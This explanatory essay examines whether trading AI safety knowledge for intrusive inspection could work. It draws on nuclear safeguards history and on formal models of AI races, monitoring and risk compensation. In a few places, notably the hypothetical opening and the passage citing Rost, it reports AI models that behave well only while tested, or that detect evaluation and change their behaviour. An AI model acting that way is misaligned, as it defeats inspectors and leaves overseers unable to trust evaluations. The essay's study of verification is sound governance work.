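# Can Offering Safety Knowledge Induce AI Developers to Accept Intrusive Inspection?

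## The proposed exchange of safety knowledge for inspection

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would trade safety knowledge for inspection. A government, a company or an international body would offer a developer something it lacks, either a technique that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm or a test that reveals whether a system is dangerous. In return, the developer would let outsiders examine its models and records. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology and accepted international inspectors.

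Suppose a company suspects that its newest model behaves well only while someone is testing it. A rival has worked out how to detect this, and will share the method if the company lets inspectors run their own tests on its models, read its training records and talk to its engineers. The company must then weigh the method's value against what the inspectors might find or leak.

In this example, the rival offers safety knowledge, meaning techniques, test results, evaluation tools and operating practices that make an AI system (or a reactor, or a weapon) less likely to cause harm. In return, it asks for intrusive inspection, or checks by outsiders who need access to things the inspected party normally keeps secret, such as staff, data centres, training records or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Inspection is one part of verification, the process of establishing whether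 a party keeps its commitments.

Inspection can require very deep access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule under which every leading developer must follow a safety case, a structured argument that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Most tools for checking compliance remotely are immature, so a government that wanted such checks soon would probably have to send inspectors to read the code. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators to have ongoing, "employee-like" access at every leading company, and unilaterally committed Anthropic to providing it.

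Governments, rival companies or an international body could make the offer. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies plan their own safety standards body, without government oversight. Others want an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would monitor safeguards and share the benefits of AI with its members.

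The recipient of the safety knowledge could be a company or a state. In models of technology races, the party ahead is the leader and the party behind is the laggard. If the leader provides the knowledge and only laggards accept inspection in return, the most capable models will be left out. The leader's systems are usually the ones that most need inspecting, but the leader may have little use for anyone else's safety techniques.

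The goods on offer also differ in how easily the supplier can withdraw them. A supplier can't take back a technique once an engineer has learned it. It can, however, keep an evaluation tool on its own computers, and it can cut off access to a model or to computing power at any time. Computing power is not safety knowledge, but it appears in these proposals largely because a supplier can withdraw it.

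### The nuclear original

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would store it and allot it to medicine, agriculture and electric power. He recommended the plan partly because governments could begin it "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection, according to the Eisenhower Library's text of the *Atoms for Peace* address (1953). His proposal was more modest than the bargain of technology for oversight that people often describe.

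The IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, introduced the link between assistance and inspection. The agency began work in 1957. Under the Statute, a member state that wants to build a research reactor, for example, asks the agency for materials, equipment or services. The agency's Board of Governors considers whether the project is feasible, whether its health and safety standards are adequate, and whether the state could get the help elsewhere. If the Board approves, the state signs an agreement not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept safeguards. Inspectors then have "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose work involves the safeguarded items, as needed to do their accounting and check compliance. When they find a breach, the Board calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members and to the United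 Nations. If the state still does nothing, the Board may suspend the help and demand the materials and equipment back.

The proposed exchange is conditional supply, meaning help that continues only while the recipient accepts stated checks. The IAEA's safeguards are a system of declarations, accounting and inspections meant to detect diversion, which is the use of peaceful help, material or training for a forbidden purpose. Peaceful nuclear help is called technical cooperation, whether it comes from the IAEA or directly from a supplier state.

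Nuclear inspections were at first tied to supplied goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the earliest safeguards guidelines applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 after years of bargaining, went much further. Article III, in the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material it produced without outside help. It also bars all members from sending nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material.

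Article IV sets out what members receive in return. It recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but specifies no amounts, suppliers or dates. States without nuclear weapons thus accepted a precise duty in exchange for a rather vague promise. They also received the nuclear powers' commitment to pursue disarmament, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that discusses the treaty as a model for AI, counts as part of the bargain. To show that technical cooperation led states to accept inspection, one would have to separate its effect from that of the other terms.

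Ordinary safeguards are strongest on what a state declares. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement between a state and the IAEA, gives inspectors wider rights to information and sites. Its aim, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. Somalia and Guinea have since joined. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's statement to the IAEA Board of June 2026 uses a narrower count, of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, and puts the new total at 140. Dozens of governments have therefore accepted basic inspection but have not brought the more intrusive form into force.

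Countries that received nuclear assistance mainly wanted fuel, reactors and trained scientists. Safety rules were a further condition of that assistance, since the IAEA's Statute empowers it to insist on health and safety measures in the projects it supports. Under the AI proposals, developers would instead receive safety knowledge in exchange for accepting inspection. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence about trading useful technology for inspection than about trading safety knowledge for it.

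### Signing, admitting, complying and giving up

Saying that such an offer "worked" can mean that the recipient signed a commitment, admitted inspectors, complied with the terms, or gave up the dangerous activity. In practice, recipients do some of these without the others, in almost every combination.

A state can sign a treaty without admitting inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five international arrangements for technologies with both harmless and dangerous uses. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly developed biological weapons, and went undetected until defectors exposed the programme.

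A state can also admit inspectors without signing the main treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT, yet the IAEA inspects particular facilities and materials in all three under what its *Legally bound* calls item-specific agreements. India and Pakistan can fully comply with these agreements and keep their nuclear weapons, because the agreements cover only the items they list.

Iran has been in several of these positions. Its safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974, according to the IAEA (2026), but what inspectors could see has varied. Iran pursued a secret programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. In 2015 it accepted limits and extensive monitoring. After the United States left that deal in 2018, Iran complied for a time and then complied less and less. The IAEA stopped its inspections during the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. A year later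 the agency was still pressing Iran to let inspections resume fully and insisting that Iran could not suspend the agreement, as reported in Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

Russia is an example of the remaining combination, a promise to respect limits without inspections. It halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2022. In 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within the numerical limits. Russia may have kept that promise, but Wasil and colleagues observe that the United States had trouble confirming it without inspectors.

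An AI developer could sign a pledge but refuse to admit inspectors. It could also open one model to evaluators while training another elsewhere, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats detecting undeclared development as a separate problem. Or it could pass every check and then build a more dangerous system that the agreement does not cover.

### What people expect from the offer

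Supporters of the exchange point out that countries have accepted inspection before, even though it is unpleasant. Wasil and colleagues count benefit-sharing among the incentives that bring states into agreements. For example, the IAEA supports nuclear energy, and the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons supports peaceful chemistry. They suggest that an AI agreement might likewise share safe applications of the technology. If the benefits continue, members have a reason to stay as well as to join, and the agreement may become self-enforcing, meaning that each side complies without an outside enforcer because breaking the agreement would leave it worse off. The case studies establish that these bodies offered benefits, but a comparison of five institutions cannot settle whether states joined because of them.

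Critics fear that offering safety knowledge would spread the capabilities the exchange is meant to contain. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes a long-running argument that sharing peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built; India's 1974 nuclear test is the usual example. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint AI safety research could spread dual-use technology and weaken the leading companies' incentive to do their own safety work.

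Sharing safety knowledge could increase risk in two ways, even if nobody cheats. First, safety work may produce a capability externality, meaning that it also makes the system more powerful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to people who want to do harm. Second, there may be risk compensation, where a developer takes more risk because it feels protected by a safety measure. For example, a company with a better warning system might release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

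A more skeptical view is that the offer matters little compared with pressure, law and access to markets. In 2015 Iran accepted monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions that were already in place. More recently, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, after a meeting with a White House task force. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so they are weak evidence for the power of pressure too. Offers and pressure are also hard to separate, because sanctions relief is a kind of offer, and a supplier who withholds fuel until inspectors arrive is applying pressure. The two views disagree about whether the offered good would have persuaded the recipient without the prospect of a penalty.

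Some think safety knowledge should not be traded at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up by scientists from several countries, holds that all nations and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety information, even with competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly describes Anthropic's founding strategy as developing safety techniques and publishing them so that other companies could adopt them.

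This argument is awkward for supporters of the exchange. If an accident at one developer would hurt everyone, a supplier who withholds a safety technique as leverage shares the risk, and the recipient knows it. Once the technique is published, nobody can keep it from those who refuse the conditions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would publish its safety findings for everyone and attract members by licensing them its other, commercially valuable innovations at affordable prices. The project could withhold those innovations, but the inducement would again be useful technology, where critics' worry about spreading dangerous capabilities is strongest.

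### Five tests for the evidence

Much of this disagreement turns on the particular good and the particular recipient, and five questions bring that out.

A supplier's leverage depends on whether the recipient wants the good and lacks another source. The IAEA's Board has to ask something similar before it approves a project, though its purpose is fair allocation. One supplier's conditions mean little if the next supplier has none, so the NPT's rule binding all member suppliers may have mattered as much as anything the treaty promised to recipients. A technique described in a published paper provides no leverage because anyone can read it.

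Suppliers can withdraw some benefits more easily than others. The IAEA can ask for a reactor part back, but it cannot recall a physicist's training. In the scheme that *The Open-Weight Paradox* outlines, serious violators could lose access to shared pools of computing power, though only if the states that control the hardware act together.

It is hard to know in advance whether the help will make the recipient more dangerous. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author point out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. A nuclear supplier can ship fuel that is enriched enough for a power station but far too little for a bomb. A supplier of AI techniques has no such threshold and must guess what the recipient will be able to do with them.

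To accept the exchange, a developer would have to value the safety knowledge more than what it would lose through inspection and compliance. The United States once rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed proprietary information, and AI companies have secrets of comparable value. Compliance could also require a developer to give up profits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a system whose safety case covers only AI research. Its owner could not use it to run a pharmaceutical company, however profitable that might be.

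Iran's political opponents exposed its secret programme, and defectors exposed the Soviet one. Cheating would be easier to detect in AI in one respect, because training a leading model takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, which are hard to hide. Judging whether the finished model is safe is harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret, and a court order could fix that. Recent frontier models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this problem. If so, a developer could hide nothing from inspectors, and they could still pass a dangerous model as safe.

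## What formal models say about such an exchange

A developer that receives such an offer has four things to weigh. Let V be the value of what the supplier offers, V₀ the value of what the developer could get elsewhere, C the cost of exposing its secrets to inspectors, and R the value of what it must give up to comply. It accepts if

V − V₀ > C + R

The condition and the numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose a test for hidden misbehaviour is worth $100 million to a company, which could otherwise build a cruder test worth $20 million. The company expects leaks through the inspectors to cost it $45 million and compliance to cost it $25 million in lost profits. The offer adds $80 million and its conditions cost $70 million, so the company accepts. If a university group then publishes a substitute worth $40 million, the offer adds only $60 million and the company refuses, even though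 the test and the inspections are unchanged. If someone publishes the test itself, V₀ equals V and the offer adds nothing.

If a regulator will fine companies that refuse inspection, the expected fine adds to the left side of the condition, which can lead a company to accept a deal it would otherwise reject.

The condition also leaves out time. Once the company's engineers have learned the test, the company already has the benefit and faces only the costs of inspection and compliance. It would then do better to end the inspections, and a supplier who foresees this won't hand over the test. For the exchange to last, the supplier must have more knowledge to give later, and both sides must expect the supplier to keep giving it.

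### A pact between a leader and a laggard

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a continuing exchange of this kind, which they compare to the NPT. Two states accumulate basic AI knowledge in units, and the leader starts some number of units ahead. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Research may produce a new unit of knowledge. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
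3. A discovery that advances the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race.
4. The state that is ahead decides how much knowledge to give the other.

A state that alone has a unit of knowledge gets the full benefit of it in every period. Once both states have it, they split the benefit, so the leader loses half the value of anything it shares. After one state reaches transformative AI first, that state receives a further gain in every later period and the other takes a loss.

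If neither state responds to the other's past actions, they race. Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one unit of older knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader ever withholds a unit or the laggard ever does research, both return to racing permanently as punishment. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to win and faces a lower risk of accidents, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research.

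Whether the threat of a race is enough to sustain the pact depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When basic knowledge is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops competing, either by accepting the pact or by dropping out unprompted. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When basic knowledge is worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. This leads to the Goldilocks effect, in which the leader may make a deal only with a laggard close enough to threaten it, while the laggard will make a deal only if it is far enough behind to doubt that it can win.

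In their worked example, the discount factor is 0.95, so a benefit next period counts for 95% of the same benefit now. Research has a 0.4 probability of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 0.1 probability of being transformative AI. The payoffs are 0.9 per period for a unit of basic knowledge, 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. A period of research also causes each state an expected 0.25 of accident damage.

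With these numbers, the laggard won't give up research unprompted, even with no hope of reaching the breakthrough first. A unit that the leader already has would bring the laggard 0.45 per period, for a present value of about 8.6. A 40% chance of finding one is therefore worth about 3.4, more than the 1.25 by which a period of research reduces the laggard's payoff, including accidents.

The leader loses the same 8.6 by handing over a unit. If the laggard is hopelessly far behind, the leader would lose only about 6.4 if the pact ended, through extra accidents and a slightly better-informed rival, so it would rather keep the unit. The leader shares only if the laggard is close enough to have a real chance of winning.

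With these parameters, the pact holds at a gap of two units. At a gap of one, the laggard defects because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At three or more, the leader defects. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, both sides have less to fear from losing. The laggard would then accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would not share at any gap. A larger penalty for losing can therefore make cooperation easier, which Stafford and Trager find surprising.

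With other parameters, the exchange works across a wider range of knowledge gaps. But AI knowledge has no standard unit, so two real developers could easily disagree about whether they were two steps apart or three.

### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find that this works in some cases, including some where sharing knowledge fails. But a paid laggard makes no progress while the leader advances, and it may eventually fall so far behind that it would give up racing anyway, at which point the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before then, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and the arrangement can unravel back to the first payment. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap doesn't grow and the laggard can always return to the race. Sharing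 succeeds where payment fails mainly when basic discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off.

This is a problem for the AI proposals because suppliers like goods they can switch off, such as an evaluation tool on their own computers. Stafford and Trager mention such access, through an online interface, as another way for the leader to compensate the laggard without sharing knowledge. The supplier can then punish the laggard by cutting off access. But having used the tool leaves the laggard no better placed to race afterward, so it has lost its means of punishing the supplier.

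It isn't obvious that safety knowledge would work better than money. In this model, the pact lasts because the knowledge that the leader shares keeps the laggard competitive. A technique that only made systems safer would, like money, leave the laggard falling behind. If the technique also made systems more capable, that capability externality would help enforce the pact, but it is also what critics of sharing fear most. Experiments are needed to measure how large such externalities are in practice.

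### Whether the pact needs inspectors

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager drop that assumption in two extensions.

In the hidden-research version, the laggard can do research secretly while still collecting knowledge from the leader. It has to pay for the research, and it can't openly use the results without revealing that it cheated. An accident would also expose the research and end the pact. For some parameter values, the laggard still gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never shares anything. The pact survives under other values, for instance if the breakthrough is probably many periods away or if accidents are likely or very harmful.

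In the hidden-discoveries version, the laggard can't see what the leader has found, so it can't demand one unit per discovery. Instead, the leader owes it one unit at fixed intervals. This can also work, but there is always some chance of collapse, because a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating.

Inspection matters when the laggard would comply with the pact if watched and cheat if not. The laggard should then be willing to accept some inspection, because the leader will otherwise offer it nothing. Where secret research wouldn't be worthwhile, the pact can survive without monitoring, so inspectors would find nothing and demanding them would burden the laggard for no benefit. Inspecting the laggard also can't help where one side would break the pact even in full view, as the leader does at a gap of three.

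The AI proposals probably belong in this last group, because people who want intrusive inspection tend to believe that very powerful systems are close, and secret research is most tempting when the breakthrough is near. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that in practice some ability to detect at least large-scale cheating will often be necessary. They also suggest that the chance to cheat a little might bring in laggards that would otherwise refuse. In the acceptance condition, looser inspection lowers both R and C.

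A larger difference between the model and the proposals is that the laggard promises restraint, not access for inspectors. While it keeps that promise, it has no dangerous new system for them to examine. Under the proposals, an AI developer would keep building, and outsiders would have to judge whether the resulting systems were safe. The result about unmonitored pacts doesn't apply to that task.

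The model also has only two players, so no other supplier can offer better terms than the leader. Neither player can invest in safety, and the pact leaves the leader free to build transformative AI without any checks. Yet inspecting the leader would be useful even within the model, because it would let the laggard tell whether the leader was unlucky or dishonest.

### The price of monitoring

A more recent paper, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models two rival countries that agree to pause work on more capable AI while they continue safety research. Each must decide whether to advance in secret. In Gan's example, a country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances alone receives 3.2, or 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts its own programme.

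Deterring a secret advance takes less monitoring than one might expect. With a 32% chance of timely detection, cheating has an average payoff of 2.5, the same as complying. But this only removes the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which may not be reassuring if success means an uncontrolled system.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), and it won't spend more than that. At Gan's assumed prices, the most they will buy is monitoring that would produce 0.056 findings per month if one of them cheated. The least they need is

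ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

where w is the number of months in which a country can still respond effectively. At the start of the pause w is 12 months, so deterrence requires about 0.032 findings per month, well within what they will pay for.

The margin shrinks over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheated would catch up with the leader faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. By month 18.9, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement unviable from the start.

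If both countries also commit to matching, verified safety research, the agreement remains viable until month 25.5, because cooperation is worth more and breaking out is less attractive. Of the models discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that safety research can help make inspection easier to accept. But the countries exchange promises to do research, not knowledge that one has and the other lacks. The dates also shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, which both feed into the payoffs.

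### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses up but not the secrets it reveals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead treat inspectors' budgets as negligible and ask what else the inspectors will see.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm, and another may respond with war or its own arms build-up. The first state can agree to monitoring as part of a deal. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

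Suppose inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter it. If any inspection with more than a 50% chance of catching one would also show the inspectors how to attack successfully, no deal will work. A more generous offer can't fix this, because the monitoring state would gain more by reneging on it.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. The suspected state could open up until the other was satisfied. On this account, arms control fails because states can't prove they aren't arming without revealing other things, and fear of cheating alone isn't enough to explain the failure.

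Coe and Vaynman support this with historical cases. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and had no such weapons, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but didn't limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem isn't confined to a few unusual cases, though it may not explain every failure to limit arms in those races.

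The two requirements conflict more when other secrets sit close to what the inspectors need to see. The conflict is milder at a civilian plant with no national security role than at a military base. It is serious for an AI developer because the model weights and training records that inspectors would want to examine are among the things a competitor would most like to steal. C in the acceptance condition therefore rises with the depth of the inspection, and it rises faster if the inspectors report to a rival. A neutral inspector, or a method that reveals only whether a model passed, might do more to secure a deal than a better safety technique would.

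### What competitors learn about the race

Inspections may also reveal how far along a developer is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether such information makes a race safer. In the model, two states have different research capabilities, and each decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and how much the winner sacrificed determines the chance of a disaster.

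Publishing both states' capabilities leads them to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically to win if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publication reduces risk overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. If the race between the leading AI developers is both close and highly decisive, inspections whose results reached competitors could increase risk.

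Timing may also matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification reduces the pressure to race while both sides are far from finishing. Near the end, the trailing side may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. The paper proposes pairing verification with some way of sharing the prize, so that coming second is less disastrous.

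A model of competing AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the emphasis on the prize. It compares companies that race with companies that follow a common rule. In the version where development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for commercial leadership before any other change closes over 90% of the difference in risk between the two. The companies also slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, since none can then get ahead. That condition is demanding, and most proposals for sharing safety knowledge try to avoid sharing capability findings.

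Developers could sometimes have a reason to accept inspection even if nobody offers them anything in return. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can race or limit their systems to what safety research can support. Holding back can be in both firms' interest without any government involvement. It is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Two firms that both want to slow down would therefore each have a reason to accept inspectors, provided the other does the same.

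### Safer systems, bolder developers

In the models discussed so far, the safety knowledge on offer is at worst harmless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a safety improvement can raise the overall chance of disaster through risk compensation, in which developers respond to the improvement by taking more risks.

Two players compete to deploy a powerful technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge about it. At the highest level, the technology is perfectly safe. Before reaching that level, a player can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A player at the middle level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a player the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both.

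In one example, one player is ahead and enmity is fairly low, meaning that losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. The outcome depends on the chance of disaster each time a player deploys its most powerful version.

| Risk per attempt with the most powerful version | What the players do in the safest outcome available |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait at first; if the laggard catches up, they deploy the weaker version |
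| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful one |
| Below about 17% | Both deploy their most powerful version at every stage |

Suppose a new technique cuts the risk per attempt from 21% to 16%. Each attempt is about a quarter safer, but players who had been holding back now make attempts too, so the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Once the risk is below 17%, no players are still holding back, and every further improvement reduces the overall risk.

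Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying their most powerful systems already, so sharing a safety technique with them is less likely to make them more reckless. Sharing is more likely to backfire among competitors who are on moderately good terms and have been careful. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until they can reduce the risk substantially.

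Another possibility is to attach conditions to the technique. If inspectors could hold the recipient to the kind of system it would have deployed without help, the improvement would bring no offsetting harm. Inspection would then be both what the recipient accepts in exchange for the technique and a safeguard against the harm the technique could do. Inspectors would need a say over what the developer deploys, not just access to its test results.

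Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about safety progress. In their model, faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to hold back together, although it may not rule out a race. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because firms that hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model still advance as fast as safety allows, so faster safety progress leads to faster capability progress. This adds no risk because the firms stop exactly at the safe level, whereas the players in *Safety Not Guaranteed* choose between a few versions and can overshoot.

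The effect of sharing safety knowledge also depends on the recipient's position in the race. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard is most dangerous when it badly wants to win and could do so by cutting corners. Helping such a laggard catch up can reduce the risk, because it can then compete with a system it understands. A laggard with little hope of winning may be better left without help, which could tempt it back into the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in the race and the history of play shaped their unsafe choices, while their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict them. These were exploratory analyses of a stylised game, so they lend the theory only modest support.

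### Subsidised computing power

A recipient can use computing power for safety work or for anything else. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the computing power they devote to safety and, in the usual case, fall as the system becomes more powerful.

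In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether cheap computing power helps everyone depends on θ, a measure of how strongly performance undermines safety. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. Doubling both amounts of computing power then multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power of (0.5 − 0.5θ), so the odds improve by about 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by about 29% if θ is 2. When the developers are identical, a lower price makes the race safer if θ is below 1 and more dangerous if θ is above 1.

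Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to a single developer makes the race more dangerous. But a large enough subsidy makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that valued more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance even without competition.

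Helping the more careful developer is not always wise either. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer is better than subsidising its competitor, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes things worse. If developers instead differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the more worried one can push its competitor to cut corners. These results come from solving the model at many combinations of parameters, not from general proofs, but they cast doubt on the idea that modest help for responsible companies is a safe default.

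The subsidies in this model are unconditional. Jensen and colleagues leave for future work a contract that would give a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety, which is close to the exchange at issue. Someone would have to verify that the developer kept its commitment, and monitoring the chips may not be enough. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

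## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

The formal models show when an exchange could last, but their results depend on payoffs that are hard to observe. Governments have given one another nuclear assistance since the 1950s, and political scientists have used that record to study what recipients did afterward.

Most of these researchers ask whether recipients went on to seek nuclear weapons, and few ask whether they admitted inspectors. The same help can lead to both. A state might join the NPT to get a reactor, let the IAEA inspect it, and find twenty years later that its engineers could also build a bomb. That would count as a success in a study of treaty membership but might count as a failure in a study of weapons programmes.

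The usual method treats each country in each year as one observation. The researcher records whether the country had received nuclear assistance and whether it then began a weapons programme. Regression is then used to compare countries that are similar in other respects, such as wealth and relations with their neighbours. This gives thousands of observations but very few weapons programmes, and that small number causes much of the disagreement.

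### Civilian agreements and sensitive technology

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled data on over 2,000 agreements in which one country promised another civilian nuclear help, covering the years from 1950 to 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that suppliers tend to think harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or providing a research reactor.

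The proposed explanation is that nuclear assistance makes building a bomb more tempting. A state with trained physicists and a working reactor needs less time and money to build one than a state starting from nothing. If a hostile neighbour appears, a weapons programme may look worthwhile to a state that has had help, even if it would have looked hopeless without that help. This would also explain why the effect was stronger among threatened states.

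Kroenig's research concerns a much narrower category, sensitive assistance, which covers bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used reactor fuel. Both processes can produce the explosive material for a bomb. According to Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that transfers of sensitive technology can increase the risk of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons), and Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that peaceful cooperation agreements can also increase it.

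A state is, unsurprisingly, more likely to build a bomb after someone gives it an enrichment plant. It is harder to tell whether other nuclear assistance also raises the risk. If it doesn't, suppliers can ban a short list of technologies and use everything else as an inducement. If Fuhrmann is right that it does, no short list would be enough, and a supplier who offers a training course in return for inspections also makes a future weapons programme a little easier.

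In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), Kroenig and three other scholars responded to Fuhrmann's article, and Fuhrmann also contributed to the exchange. Kroenig's own book provides some support for the narrower view. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists the book among several quantitative works that often find a surprisingly weak link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons.

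Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*. Earlier researchers had left out this aid, which is more widely available than help from any single country. According to Miller's summary of the evidence, states that received IAEA help with the fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to used fuel) were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

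This may be the most troubling nuclear finding for people who want an international AI body to combine help with inspection, because the IAEA does both and its involvement apparently didn't eliminate the risk. But the result concerns only the IAEA help most closely related to weapons, so it doesn't show that the agency's work in medicine or farming is also dangerous. In that respect, it fits Kroenig's account at least as well as Fuhrmann's.

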